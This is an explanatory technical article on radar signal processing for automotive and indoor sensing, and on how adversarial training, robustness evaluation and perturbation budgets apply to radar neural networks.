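# Adversarial training and data augmentation for automotive and millimetre-wave radar networks

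## How radar echoes become network inputs, and where a disturbance can enter

Automotive radar transmits radio waves a few millimetres long and uses the echoes to measure how far away objects are, in what direction they lie, and how fast they approach or recede. Carmakers use it for adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking, and developers use similar chips indoors to recognise gestures and detect falls. Neural networks now do much of the interpretation, for instance by labelling a moving reflection as a cyclist or a pattern of motion as a fall. Like image classifiers, these networks can give a wrong answer when someone makes a small change to their input that is designed to cause an error. Ordinary noise, or the radar of an oncoming car, can cause errors too.

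Researchers have tried to train radar networks to withstand disturbances. In adversarial training, the network learns from inputs with worst-case changes, computed against it as training proceeds. In data augmentation, it also learns from copies of the training samples altered with noise, simulated interference or other changes. How much either method helps depends on the kind of data the network receives and where in the radar the disturbance enters.

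### From chirp to range-Doppler map

The most common type of automotive radar is frequency-modulated continuous-wave (FMCW) radar, which transmits chirps, tones whose frequency rises at a steady rate. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Deep Radar Perception for Autonomous Driving*, describe how the receiver turns the echoes into measurements. A chirp covering bandwidth B in time T_c has slope S = B/T_c. Aydogdu, Carvajal and colleagues (2019), in *Radar Interference Mitigation for Automated Driving*, simulate a radar whose chirps start at 77 GHz and sweep 1 GHz in 20 microseconds, a slope of 50 MHz per microsecond.

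An echo from an object at distance r arrives after a delay of 2r/c, where c is the speed of light. By then the transmitter has moved to a higher frequency, so the echo's frequency is lower than the transmitter's by a constant amount, the beat frequency 2Sr/c. With the values above, a car 70 m away returns its echo after 0.47 microseconds and produces a beat of about 23 MHz. The receiver mixes the incoming signal with the outgoing chirp by multiplying the two. The product contains the sum and the difference of their frequencies, and a low-pass filter removes the sum, leaving the beat. A converter can then sample the beat at megahertz rates, although the sweep spans a gigahertz. In practice the samples are complex numbers, which carry both amplitude and phase.

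One chirp gives distance but almost no information about speed, so the radar sends a frame of many chirps, and its processor stacks the samples in a matrix with one row per chirp. A Fourier transform along each row, the range transform, separates the beat frequencies and so the distances. A moving object's beat frequency hardly changes from one chirp to the next, but the phase of its echo shifts by 4πvT_c/λ, where v is its radial velocity (the part along the line of sight) and λ is the wavelength, 3.9 mm at 77 GHz. A second Fourier transform down the columns, the Doppler transform, measures how fast the phase changes. A pedestrian walking towards the radar at 1.4 m/s covers only 0.028 mm in 20 microseconds, but that shifts the phase by about 5 degrees. Over a thousand chirps, the shifts add up to about 14 full cycles, which is easy to measure.

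The result is a range-Doppler map, a grid of complex values indexed by distance and radial velocity. Walls and furniture do not move, so their echoes collect at zero velocity. *Doppler-Domain Respiratory Amplification for Semi-Static Human Occupancy Detection* (2026) notes that these echoes produce a very strong signal that indoor systems have to suppress.

Two formulas, which Yao, Guan and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring Radar Data Representations in Autonomous Driving*, tabulate, give the smallest differences the map can resolve:

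- range resolution = c/(2B)
- velocity resolution = λ/(2T), where T is the duration of the frame

Range resolution improves with a wider sweep and is 15 cm at a bandwidth of 1 GHz. Velocity resolution is the wavelength divided by twice the frame duration, so it improves with a longer frame. A frame of a thousand 20-microsecond chirps lasts 20 ms, which at a wavelength of 3.9 mm gives a velocity resolution of about 0.1 m/s.

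A radar needs several antennas to measure direction. An echo arriving at an angle θ reaches neighbouring receivers with a phase difference of 2πd sin θ/λ, where d is their spacing. Another Fourier transform, across the antennas, converts these phase differences to angles. With half-wavelength spacing, the resolution straight ahead is 2/N radians for N receiving channels. Using several transmitters increases the number of channels. For example, three transmitters and four receivers act like twelve receivers and resolve roughly 10 degrees. Newer "4D" radars, which also measure elevation, reach about 1 degree according to the review by Zhou and colleagues. Running the angle transform on every cell produces a three-dimensional range-azimuth-Doppler tensor.

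### CFAR and the radar point cloud

Most cells in the map contain only noise. The usual way to find the others is constant false alarm rate (CFAR) detection, which adapts its threshold to the local background. The processor squares the magnitude of each complex value to get power, then slides a window across the map. The cell under test is in the middle of the window, with a few guard cells around it that the calculation skips and reference cells beyond those. The processor estimates the background power from the reference cells, multiplies it by a set factor, and keeps the cell under test if its power exceeds the product. Zhou and colleagues give a factor of 10 dB (tenfold) or less for automotive use. Such a low threshold misses few real objects but produces false detections that later filtering has to remove.

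A decision about one cell thus depends on its neighbours. Suppose the background power is 1 everywhere, the window has 16 reference cells and the factor is 10. The threshold is then 10, so a reflection of power 50 is detected. If one of the reference cells also contains a reflection of power 160, their average rises to about 11 and the threshold to about 109, and the weaker object is no longer detected although nothing about it has changed. Ordered-statistics CFAR avoids this failure by sorting the reference cells and using, for example, a middle value. Yao and colleagues note that it relies on prior knowledge of how many interfering objects the window may contain.

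The cells that remain form the radar point cloud, a list of detections with distance, angle, radial velocity and usually reflected power. Chips that output points often run CFAR before estimating angles to save computation. In *Tesla-Rapture* (2021), a gesture-recognition system built on a Texas Instruments sensor, the chip computes angles only at the CFAR peaks. In *Radar-Inertial Odometry For Computationally Constrained Aerial Navigation* (2026), the processor prepares the map for CFAR by averaging over the antennas and squaring the magnitudes.

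Commercial car radars deliver point clouds, which are compact but leave out most of the radar map. *FreqPKC* (2026) and *DRaGAN* (2026) both describe the loss of information as substantial, and a pedestrian may appear as a handful of points or none. It is less clear whether this makes point clouds a worse input. *Revisiting Radar Perception With Spectral Point Clouds* (2026) finds no established view on which representation suits deep learning best, and argues that networks on point clouds need not do worse than networks on dense maps.

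### Micro-Doppler spectrograms and the cadence-velocity diagram

A separate branch of the chain recognises kinds of motion. When a person walks, the torso moves at a nearly steady speed while the arms and legs swing, moving alternately faster and slower than the torso. The torso gives a strong echo in a narrow band of velocities, and the limbs give a weaker echo over a wider band. A micro-Doppler spectrogram shows these velocities over time. Running and walking have different swing periods in the spectrogram, and a car looks different from both because it has no limbs.

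*Corruption Robustness Analysis of Radar Micro-Doppler Classification for Human Activity Recognition* (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways to compute a micro-Doppler spectrogram, which shows velocity over time. For a complete recording, the processor applies the range transform, filters out stationary reflections, and then runs a short-time Fourier transform. This cuts the signal into short, usually overlapping windows and transforms each one separately into a column of velocities. For continuous monitoring, the processor makes an ordinary range-Doppler map for each frame, sums over the distances where the person is, and stacks the resulting columns. This is equivalent to a short-time transform with a window one frame long. With either method, a longer window separates velocities more finely but blurs changes in speed. At 77 GHz, a 20 ms window separates velocities 0.1 m/s apart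 and a 100 ms window separates velocities 0.02 m/s apart, but an arm can change speed considerably within 100 ms.

Another Fourier transform, along the time axis of the spectrogram, gives the cadence-velocity diagram (CVD). It shows how often each velocity recurs, so a steady gait appears as a few distinct frequencies. Czerkawski, Clemente and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness of Deep Neural Networks for Micro-Doppler Radar Classification*, keep only the magnitude of this transform. Delaying the whole motion changes only the phase of each component, so their diagram stays the same if the person starts to move a little earlier or later, apart from whatever enters or leaves at the edges of the recording. Zhou and colleagues (2023) call the CVD a reversible transformation that loses no information. This is true only if the phase is kept, so the two descriptions of the CVD refer to different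 inputs.

### What the networks produce, and what counts as an error

The representation usually determines the task. A micro-Doppler spectrogram or CVD contains no usable position information, so networks assign one label to the whole recording, and an error is a wrong label. In the Glasgow dataset of indoor activities, which both spectrogram studies use, the labels are walking, sitting down, standing up, picking up an object, drinking and falling.

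Networks use range-Doppler maps and range-azimuth-Doppler tensors to find and locate road users. The label for such an input may be a box around the cells that belong to a car, or a mask that assigns every cell to a class such as pedestrian, cyclist or background. For point clouds, the label is a class for each point or a box in space. Besides giving an object the wrong class, as a classifier can, these networks may miss it, misplace it or report one that does not exist. A single accuracy figure captures these failures poorly, so detection studies use other scores.

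An adversarial example is an input with a small, deliberate change that makes the network go wrong. Han, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *RF Sensing Security and Malicious Exploitation*, a survey of attacks on radio-based sensing, write the condition as follows. For a network f and an input x, there is a change δ such that

‖δ‖ < ε and f(x + δ) ≠ f(x).

The double bars stand for a norm, which measures the size of the change. A common choice is the largest change to any single value. The limit ε is the perturbation budget. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the network's structure and weights and can calculate which changes raise its error fastest. The usual example is projected gradient descent (PGD), which takes many small steps of this kind within the budget. A black-box attacker lacks that knowledge and must query the network or practise on a substitute. These terms have a different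 meaning in the literature on forged radar echoes. In the survey by Han and colleagues, a white-box attacker knows the radar's settings, such as its chirp slope and frame period, but may know nothing about any network that processes its data.

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test samples that a network classifies correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly when an attack may change each sample within a stated budget:

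clean accuracy = share of samples with f(x) = y
robust accuracy = share of samples with f(x + δ) = y for every allowed δ

Here y is the true label. Researchers can't try every δ, so they run a particular attack and count the inputs that are still classified correctly. A weak attack leaves more of these than a strong one, so measured robust accuracy is an upper limit on the true figure. Corruption robustness measures average performance under non-adversarial damage, such as noise or dropped frames, not the worst case.

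### Four places where a disturbance gets in

Receiver noise arises in the radar's own electronics and is always present. Aydogdu and colleagues model it as an independent random complex number added to each sample. The Fourier transforms largely suppress it, because the echo adds up in phase across samples and the noise does not. For 1,000 chirps of 500 samples each, this improves the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 57 dB.

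Mutual interference enters through the antenna from other radars in ordinary operation. It can be much stronger than an echo because it travels only one way, so its power falls with the square of distance, while the power of an echo falls with the fourth power. If an interfering radar of equal power and a car that reflects like a 10 m² target are both 100 m away, the formulas of Aydogdu and colleagues give interference more than 12,000 times (41 dB) stronger than the echo. Only the part of the interference inside the receiver's filter band gets through. If the two radars use the same chirp settings, the result can be a ghost target, a sharp peak where there is no object. If their settings differ widely, the energy spreads out and raises the noise floor, which hides weak reflectors such as pedestrians.

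An injected signal also enters through the antenna, but someone has sent or reflected it on purpose. It may be noise meant to blind the radar (jamming) or an imitation echo meant to create, move or hide a target (spoofing). A specially built reflector can spoof without a transmitter. The injected signal must pass through the mixer, the filter and every transform before it reaches a network.

A digital attack edits data that the radar has already recorded or processed, so it requires access to the data inside the system. It can alter each cell of a spectrogram separately, which gives it 16,384 cells to change at the 128 by 128 input size used by Czerkawski and colleagues. Zhou and colleagues (2023) consider data-level attacks hard to carry out on a real radar because of the complex processing between the received signal and the data.

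| Stage | Output | Linear in the received signal? | What can enter here |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antenna and receiver | Analogue signal | Yes, unless the receiver saturates | Injected signal, mutual interference, receiver noise |
| Mixing, filtering, sampling | Complex samples | Yes, apart from rounding and clipping | Further receiver noise; digital attack on stored samples |
| Range, Doppler and angle transforms | Complex map or tensor | Yes | Digital attack |
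| Short-time Fourier transform | Complex spectrogram | Yes | Digital attack |
| Magnitude, power or logarithm | Power map, spectrogram image, CVD | No | Digital attack |
| CFAR | Point cloud | No | Digital attack that adds, moves or deletes points |

A processing step is linear if its output for two signals together equals the sum of its outputs for each alone. Mixing is linear because it multiplies the received signal by the radar's own chirp, which does not depend on what arrives. Echoes, interference, injected signals and noise therefore add at every step up to the complex map, and an injected signal contributes the same δ to the map whatever the scene contains. Networks that take the real and imaginary parts as separate channels, like those of Czerkawski and colleagues on spectrograms, receive data from this linear part of the chain.

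After the magnitude step, the echo and the disturbance no longer simply add. If an echo of amplitude 1 and a disturbance of amplitude 0.1 fall in the same cell, the power rises from 1 to 1.21 when their phases agree and falls to 0.81 when they are opposite. An attacker who does not know the phase of the echo cannot choose which happens. The logarithm, which engineers use to fit strong and weak echoes into one image, makes the same disturbance appear larger in weak cells. On a decibel scale, it changes the strong cell by less than 1 dB but raises an empty cell with noise of amplitude 0.01 by about 20 dB. Applying the same limit to every cell therefore permits physically very different changes on a complex map and on a decibel image.

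CFAR compares each cell with a threshold, so a small disturbance can change its output abruptly. A disturbance that pushes a single cell across its threshold adds or removes a whole point, while one that pushes no cell across leaves the same points in place, though it can slightly shift their measured strength or angle. The threshold also blocks attacks such as PGD, which rely on the gradient of the network's error with respect to the signal. The gradient through a hard threshold is zero almost everywhere, so a researcher who wants to attack a point-cloud network through the raw signal has to replace the threshold with a smooth approximation or search without gradients.

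## How adversarial training works on radar data

Ordinary training adjusts a network's weights to reduce its average error on the training samples. Adversarial training reduces its error on altered versions of those samples, each changed in the most harmful way that the perturbation budget permits. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote this as one optimisation problem inside another:

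min over θ of the average over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f_θ(x + δ), y) ]

θ stands for the weights, and ‖δ‖∞ for the largest change to any single input value. L is the loss, which grows as the network gives the true label y a lower probability. The inner maximum is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimum is training against that attack. If the inner maximum is small for a sample, the loss on that sample stays low under any change within the budget. Nobody can compute the maximum exactly for a large network, so training uses an attack that approximates it, and the protection depends on how close the approximation is.

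Zhou and colleagues doubt that anyone could edit the data inside a working radar, but *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives a reason to study worst cases even without an attacker. If a system fails on one input in a billion, a test on a million random inputs has less than a 0.1% chance of revealing the fault, while a deliberate search for failures may find it.

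### Projected gradient descent on four cells

Mądry and colleagues approximate the inner maximum with PGD, which starts from a random δ within the budget and repeats one update:

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L), −ε, ε)

The gradient ∇L measures how fast the loss rises with each input value. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every value moves by the same step size α. The projection clips any change larger than ε to that limit.

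As an example, take four neighbouring cells of a range-Doppler map, scaled so that the strongest cells are near 1:

| | Slower | Faster |
|---|---|---|
| Nearer | 0.80 | 0.30 |
| Farther | 0.10 | 0.05 |

A tiny classifier multiplies the top row by 2 and 1 and the bottom row by −1 and −3, adds the products and subtracts 1.4 to get a score. A positive score means "pedestrian", which is the true label. The score is 1.60 + 0.30 − 0.10 − 0.15 − 1.40 = 0.25, so the classifier is correct, and the loss ln(1 + e^−score) is 0.58.

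Raising the score lowers the loss, so the loss gradient is negative in the top row and positive in the bottom row. With ε = 0.1, α = 0.01 and a start at δ = 0, the first step changes the cells to 0.79, 0.29, 0.11 and 0.06. The score drops by 0.01 × (2 + 1 + 1 + 3) = 0.07, to 0.18, and the loss rises to 0.61. After four steps the score is −0.03 and the classifier outputs "background". After ten steps every cell has changed by the maximum of 0.1, the score is −0.45 and the loss is 0.94. An eleventh step would increase each change to 0.11, and clipping would reduce it to 0.10.

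The outer step now treats the altered patch (0.70, 0.20, 0.20, 0.15) as an ordinary pedestrian sample and updates the weights. With a learning rate of 0.1, the score on this patch rises from −0.45 to −0.35. For a whole batch, the procedure is:

```
draw a batch of samples x with labels y
δ = random values between −ε and ε
repeat K times:
    g = gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to δ
    δ = clip(δ + α · sign(g), −ε, ε)
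h = gradient of L(f(x + δ), y) with respect to the weights θ
θ = θ − learning rate · h
```

The last two lines treat the worst δ as fixed, although it depends on the weights. Danskin's theorem justifies this for smooth functions, because the gradient of a maximum equals the ordinary gradient at the point where the maximum occurs. Neural networks have kinks, and PGD reaches only an approximate maximum, so the theorem does not strictly apply. Mądry and colleagues nevertheless found that the loss on attacked samples fell steadily during training. They also attacked single images from 100,000 random starting points and got very similar final losses, which suggests that one start per sample is enough for training.

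Random noise of the same size is a poor substitute for the inner loop. If a linear classifier has n weights of similar size m, the worst change shifts its score by εmn, while random changes of ±ε mostly cancel and typically shift it by εm√n. For a 128 by 128 spectrogram, the worst change therefore shifts the score 128 times as far as random changes typically do. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, tested both kinds of training on handwritten digits. A network trained with neither misclassified 89% of attacked digits, one trained with random noise 86%, and one trained on adversarial examples 18%.

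### What the inner loop costs

Each inner step needs a forward pass through the network to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute the gradient. Twenty inner steps therefore add 20 pairs of passes to the one pair that updates the weights, so a batch takes about 21 times as much computation as in ordinary training.

The extra computation is manageable for small radar datasets. Czerkawski and colleagues train on half of 1,752 recordings for at most 50 epochs (passes through the training data), or 43,800 pairs of forward and backward passes through the network. With 20 inner steps, this would rise to about 920,000. Seven-step training on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 small training photographs, needs that many in a little over two epochs. The factor of 21 matters more for detectors that read whole range-azimuth-Doppler tensors, because their inputs are much larger. The trained network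 still runs at its usual speed, since the attack is used only during training.

Robustness can also require a larger network. Mądry and colleagues found that small networks trained against PGD sometimes gave every input the same label, although the same networks learned the clean task well. Developers who need a small network for an embedded radar processor may run into this problem.

### Single-step training and its sudden failure

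The cheapest inner step is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced. It moves every value straight to the limit:

δ = ε · sign(∇L)

In the four-cell example, FGSM gives the same result as ten steps of PGD because the classifier is linear and its gradient always points the same way. In a deep network, the gradient can change direction within the budget, so one large step may miss the worst point. However, FGSM needs only two pairs of forward and backward passes per batch.

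*Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) compared several versions of adversarial training on CIFAR-10, allowing changes of up to 8 on the 0-to-255 brightness scale to each pixel value. Every network was tested with 50 steps of PGD from ten random starts.

| Training attack | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step of size ε from δ = 0 | 85.2% | 0.0% | 12 min |
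| One step of size ε from a random start | 85.3% | 44.0% | 12 min |
| One step of size 1.25ε from a random start | 83.8% | 46.1% | 12 min |
| One step of size 2ε from a random start | 86.1% | 0.0% | 12 min |
| Seven steps (PGD) | 82.5% | 50.7% | 69 min |

Both networks with no robustness have high clean accuracy, so clean accuracy does not reveal the failure. Wong and colleagues named it catastrophic overfitting because the network learns to resist only the attack it trains on. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) recorded a run in which accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 45% to 0.5% within a single epoch. Pan then repeated the training, saving the weights every 25 batches, and found that the collapse took only about 75 batches. During the collapse, clean accuracy rose and the network still resisted the single-step attack. The training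 loss hardly changed, so nothing in training pushed the weights back.

*Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes an early sign of the collapse, a few abnormal training samples whose "attack" lowers the loss when it should raise it. Researchers still disagree about the cause. *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training* (2026) notes that no systematic explanation exists and offers one based on hidden triggers. *SORA* (2026) reviews remedies including larger random starts, step sizes that adapt during training and penalties on the abnormal samples.

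Pan's remedy keeps a running average of the weights and restores that average when accuracy under ten-step PGD on held-out images drops by more than eight percentage points. None of the four CIFAR-10 runs collapsed, though Pan calculates that four successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 53%. The method reached 50.45% robust accuracy in about an hour of training, while the best multi-step reference reached 50.49% in about two hours. Single-step training can match multi-step training on images, but it needs regular checks with a stronger attack. On a dataset of a few hundred radar recordings, the time saved hardly justifies the risk of collapse.

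### Mixing in clean samples, and the TRADES loss

Mądry and colleagues train on attacked samples only. Goodfellow and colleagues instead minimise a weighted sum of the two losses:

a · L(f(x), y) + (1 − a) · L(f(x + δ), y)

They set a to 0.5 and did not explore other values. The clean term keeps the network fitted to the data it will normally receive, but reduces robustness somewhat if the two terms conflict.

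Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed with a simple example that robustness and accuracy can conflict. Their example divides a line into strips of width ε and gives neighbouring strips opposite labels. A classifier that labels every strip correctly makes no errors on clean data, but a shift of at most ε can move any point into a strip with the other label, so its robust accuracy is zero. A classifier that always gives the same label is right half the time, with or without an attack. Robust error is the sum of the ordinary errors and the correctly classified points that lie too close to a decision boundary.

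Their loss, TRADES, has a term for each part:

L(f(x), y) + β · max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(f(x), f(x + δ))

The second term penalises any difference between the network's outputs on the clean and attacked samples, whether or not the clean output is correct. The penalty is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are, as *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (2020) describes. The inner loop has to start from a slightly perturbed sample because at δ = 0 the two outputs are identical and the gradient is zero.

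The weight β controls the trade-off between robust and clean accuracy. On CIFAR-10, raising it from 0.1 to 5 increased robust accuracy from 26.5% to 50.6% and reduced clean accuracy from 91.3% to 81.7%. On handwritten digits, the same change reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a percentage point, so the loss depends heavily on the task. The second term needs no labels, so training can also use unlabelled recordings. This could be useful for radar, where Zhou and colleagues complain that datasets have little variety, provided the extra recordings come from more varied conditions.

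### Choices that radar forces on the developer

Attacks on photographs usually change the pixel values that the network reads. A radar developer must choose which quantity the inner loop may change, and this choice determines what the network learns to withstand.

In the two-channel spectrograms of Czerkawski and colleagues, the attack may change the real and imaginary parts of each cell by up to 0.1 each. A cell can therefore move by 0.1 along either axis but by 0.14 diagonally. This difference has no physical meaning, because at 77 GHz an echo's phase turns by 45 degrees when the target moves about a quarter of a millimetre. A limit on the amplitude of the complex change would treat all phases alike. If the network reads magnitudes, its input contains no phase, but the inner loop must also keep every value at or above zero, because a magnitude cannot be negative.

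Neighbouring spectrogram cells also depend on one another. Czerkawski and colleagues compute their spectrograms with windows of 64 samples that overlap by 48, so each radar sample contributes to four neighbouring columns, and a real change in the signal would appear in all four. PGD on the finished spectrogram can alter a single column, and most of the patterns it produces correspond to no signal that a radar could receive. Training against these patterns may waste some of the network's capacity.

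The scale matters because the budget limits changes to the network's input values. A fixed limit on decibel values permits the same percentage change in every cell, while a fixed limit on linear values permits a larger percentage change in weak cells. The position of the normalisation also matters. If the processor divides each recording by its own maximum, a fixed budget applied after the division is the same fraction of every recording's peak, but one applied before it is a larger fraction of the peak in weak recordings. For an attack before the division, the inner loop must also compute gradients through the division, because changing the strongest cell rescales all the others.

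The inner loop can change the raw samples and run the whole processing chain at every step, which keeps the perturbation closer to what an antenna could receive. The Fourier transforms are easy to differentiate because each one multiplies the samples by a fixed matrix. The backward pass multiplies the gradient by the conjugate transpose of that matrix, which is an inverse Fourier transform apart from a scale factor. The magnitude has no defined gradient at exactly zero, and the gradient of the logarithm grows without limit as a cell's magnitude approaches zero, so the code needs a small positive constant inside the logarithm. The perturbation budget also needs a new value, because changes of amplitude ε to 512 samples can add up to a peak of 512ε in one cell after an unnormalised transform.

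Goodwin, Brown and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Robust Representations for Automatic Target Recognition*, trained a network in this way on simulated images from an airborne synthetic aperture radar, which combines echoes from along its flight path into a detailed picture. They applied FGSM to the complex frequency samples, then formed the image, converted it to decibels and normalised it. Accuracy fell from 89.6% to 87.1%. The average change needed to alter the network's classification rose from 2.01% to 2.13% of the image's size. Each figure had a spread of about 0.11 percentage points, so the improvement is barely distinguishable from chance. They measured it with changes to the pixels of the finished image, although they had trained against changes to the signal, so a test on the signal might have shown a larger gain.

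The slides of Majumder (2024), in *Adversarial ML Radar Literature*, summarise a 2020 study that perturbed the finished images for MSTAR, a set of measured military-vehicle images, and the data before image formation for CVDome, a set of simulated signals from civilian cars. Robust accuracies are not comparable between experiments whose perturbations are applied at different stages, even when the reported ε is the same.

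### When a network only looks robust

An attack such as PGD can fail because the network is robust or because its gradients are useless. Researchers call the second case gradient masking. The four-cell classifier shows how it can arise. Multiplying all its weights and its constant by 100 makes every score 100 times larger without changing its sign, so the classifier makes the same decisions and the same four steps still fool it. But the clean score is now 25, and in 32-bit arithmetic the probability of "pedestrian" rounds to exactly 1. The gradient is proportional to one minus this probability, so the computed gradient is zero. PGD starting from δ = 0 then has no direction to move in, and the test records the classifier as robust.

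Radar processing can also produce this result by accident in several ways. A decibel image often has a floor, so raising a cell far below it has no effect until the cell reaches the floor. Rounding a spectrogram to 256 grey levels and applying a CFAR threshold both have zero gradient almost everywhere. An evaluator who attacks through any of these steps without a smooth replacement will overestimate the network's robustness.

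Zhang and colleagues list six published image defences that relied on masked gradients. Stronger attacks reduced robust accuracy to between 0% and 15% for the five defences tested on CIFAR-10, and to 55% for the sixth, which was tested on handwritten digits. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) explains that masking makes particular attacks inefficient without removing the adversarial examples. A sound test therefore has to use more than one kind of attack.

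The simplest additions are more steps and more random starts. Mądry and colleagues measured 50.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Pan found a much larger gap after catastrophic overfitting, when a network had 86% robust accuracy against three-step PGD but failed against ten-step PGD. Random starts would also reveal the weakness of the rescaled four-cell classifier, because many of them lie outside its flat region.

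Evaluators can check the strength of a direct attack by comparing it with a transferred one, in which they compute adversarial examples on a second network and feed them to the network being tested. An attacker who knows the tested network's weights could do the same, so a direct attack that does less damage than a transferred one is too weak. In a mild case from Czerkawski and colleagues, an adversarially trained network that reads cadence-velocity diagrams keeps 80% accuracy under direct PGD and 78% under examples transferred from another network. The difference is only about nine of 438 test recordings, but it means that 80% overstates the robust accuracy and that more steps or restarts might lower the figure further. The direct attack was stronger for all their other networks.

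Gradient-free attacks try changes to the input and observe only the network's output, so masked gradients do not hinder them. Most current image studies use AutoAttack, a standard suite that combines such an attack with several gradient-based ones. In Pan's comparison, the weaker test, 50-step PGD, overstates the robustness of both Pan's method and a competing one, LIET, and reverses their order. LIET scores 56.0% and Pan's method 54.6% under PGD, but LIET scores 50.0% and Pan's method 50.5% under AutoAttack.

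A standard suite of attacks is still only a minimum. Carlini and colleagues argue that evaluators should design attacks against the particular defence, assuming an attacker who knows every detail of it except replaceable secrets such as fresh random numbers. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) does this for thirteen published defences. In most cases this meant looking for a loss function on which gradient descent could succeed, choosing a way to minimise it, and using each failed attempt to improve the next. For the rescaled four-cell classifier, attacking the score instead of the loss is enough, since the score's gradient never vanishes.

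### A defence for radar range profiles

Adapting the attack is especially important when a defence has several parts. Shen, Chen and Zhong (2026), in *Robustness of Radar Intelligent Recognition Models Under Adversarial Samples Attacks*, protect a small convolutional network that identifies aircraft and other air targets. Its input is a high-resolution range profile, which *JointHRRP-Net* (2026) describes as a one-dimensional picture of how strongly a target reflects at each distance along the line of sight. Their figures do not transfer directly to road traffic, because a profile of one air target contains none of the parked cars, guard rails and overlapping echoes of a street.

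The defence has three stages. Fast adversarial training makes the classifier more robust. A denoising autoencoder, a network trained to reproduce clean profiles from altered ones, removes part of the perturbation before the input reaches the classifier. An anomaly detector after the classifier flags suspicious inputs. On 6,000 measured samples from three types of target, the combination reduced the attack success rate to 9.2% and lowered accuracy on clean data by 2.1 percentage points. The extra stages increased the time per decision by less than 20%.

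The loss of accuracy is modest, but the 9.2% attack success rate applies to all three stages together and does not show how much adversarial training contributes. Shen and colleagues used FGSM, PGD and transferred examples to assess the original classifier. The usual forms of these attacks do not account for a denoiser or detector around the network. A test adapted to this defence would compute gradients through the autoencoder and classifier together, and penalise changes that raise the detector's anomaly score. A success rate that stayed near 9% under such a test would be good evidence of robustness within the chosen budget.

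## How the size of the allowed perturbation is chosen

A robust accuracy figure means little unless the size of the allowed perturbation, ε, is reported with it. A classifier that keeps 80% accuracy under changes of 0.01 may fall to zero under changes of 0.1, and whether 0.1 is a trivial or drastic change depends on the units of the input. Many common ways of choosing ε come from research on photographs.

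### What the limit stands for in a photograph

For photographs, the limit is usually chosen to keep the change imperceptible to humans. *Hard-label based Small Query Black-box Adversarial Attack* (2024) gives this reason and adds that a large change could alter what the picture shows. At the limit of 8 out of 255 that Wong and colleagues used, a picture of a frog still looks like a frog. The true label therefore stays valid, which is necessary for f(x + δ) ≠ y to count as an error.

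Radar maps are not normally viewed by a person who might notice a perturbation. Ozbulak, Vandersmissen and colleagues attacked networks that recognise six hand gestures from sequences of range-Doppler frames in *Investigating the significance of adversarial attacks and their relation to interpretability* (2021). They note that people find these frames much harder to interpret than photographs, and that small changes can make a frame invalid as data. Their attack nevertheless uses a step size borrowed from images, 0.0015 on a scale from 0 to 1, which they describe as half a pixel value.

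They also tested an attack that changes only the padding, the copies of a median frame that software appends to recordings shorter than 50 frames. With a median largest change of 0.012, the attack succeeded in 84% of white-box attempts on one type of network, and they stress that it is hard to spot by eye. But no radio wave can alter frames that software inserts, so a perturbation can be small, hard to see and effective even when an attacker could not cause it through the antenna.

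The perturbation budget for radar data needs to be based on a physical quantity rather than on what a person can see. Developers can use the receiver's noise level if they are concerned about noise, or the power an attacker could deliver if they are concerned about attacks.

### Limits per cell, on energy and on points

The limit on the largest single change, called L∞, applies to each cell separately. An energy limit, L2, instead bounds the square root of the summed squares:

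‖δ‖₂ = √(|δ_1|² + … + |δ_n|²) ≤ ε

The squared L2 norm of a perturbation is its energy if the input values are amplitudes, but not if they are in decibels.

Which attack makes the smaller changes depends on the norm. Ozbulak and colleagues attacked the smaller of two convolutional networks with an iterative method much like PGD. Its successful changes had a median L∞ size of 0.003 and a median L2 size of 0.79. The Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a small L2 size, gave a median L∞ size of 0.02, roughly seven times larger, and a median L2 size of 0.50, over a third smaller. Each input has 504,000 values, so an L2 size of 0.79 is a root-mean-square change of only 0.0011 per value.

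Engineers usually express energy as a ratio in decibels. Gopalakrishnan and Hailes (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing*, a study of sensing with Wi-Fi signals, set their budgets this way:

signal-to-perturbation ratio R = 10 log₁₀(‖x‖₂² / ‖δ‖₂²)
‖δ‖₂ = 10^(−R/20) · ‖x‖₂

Unlike with ε, a higher ratio means a smaller perturbation. A ratio of 40 dB allows a perturbation with 1% of the signal's L2 norm, 20 dB allows 10%, 10 dB allows 32% and 5 dB allows 56%.

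This ratio limits the perturbation's total energy but not how that energy is distributed across the map. At 20 dB, the perturbation has 1% of the signal's energy. In a map of 128 by 128 cells, that equals the signal energy of 164 average cells. An attacker may put all of it into one cell, where the perturbation would be 22 dB above the average signal energy per cell.

The ratio also depends on what counts as signal. If the map includes a wall that reflects 30 dB more energy than a pedestrian, a 20 dB budget permits a perturbation 10 dB stronger than the pedestrian's echo. Removing stationary echoes before computing the ratio avoids this.

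A perturbation budget can limit both the total change and the change to each value. For images, *Don't Waste the Noise* (2026) allows an average absolute change of 4/255 per value and sets a separate maximum for each value. On a radar map, the total limit could represent an attacker's power, and the maximum for each cell could depend on the noise and clutter there.

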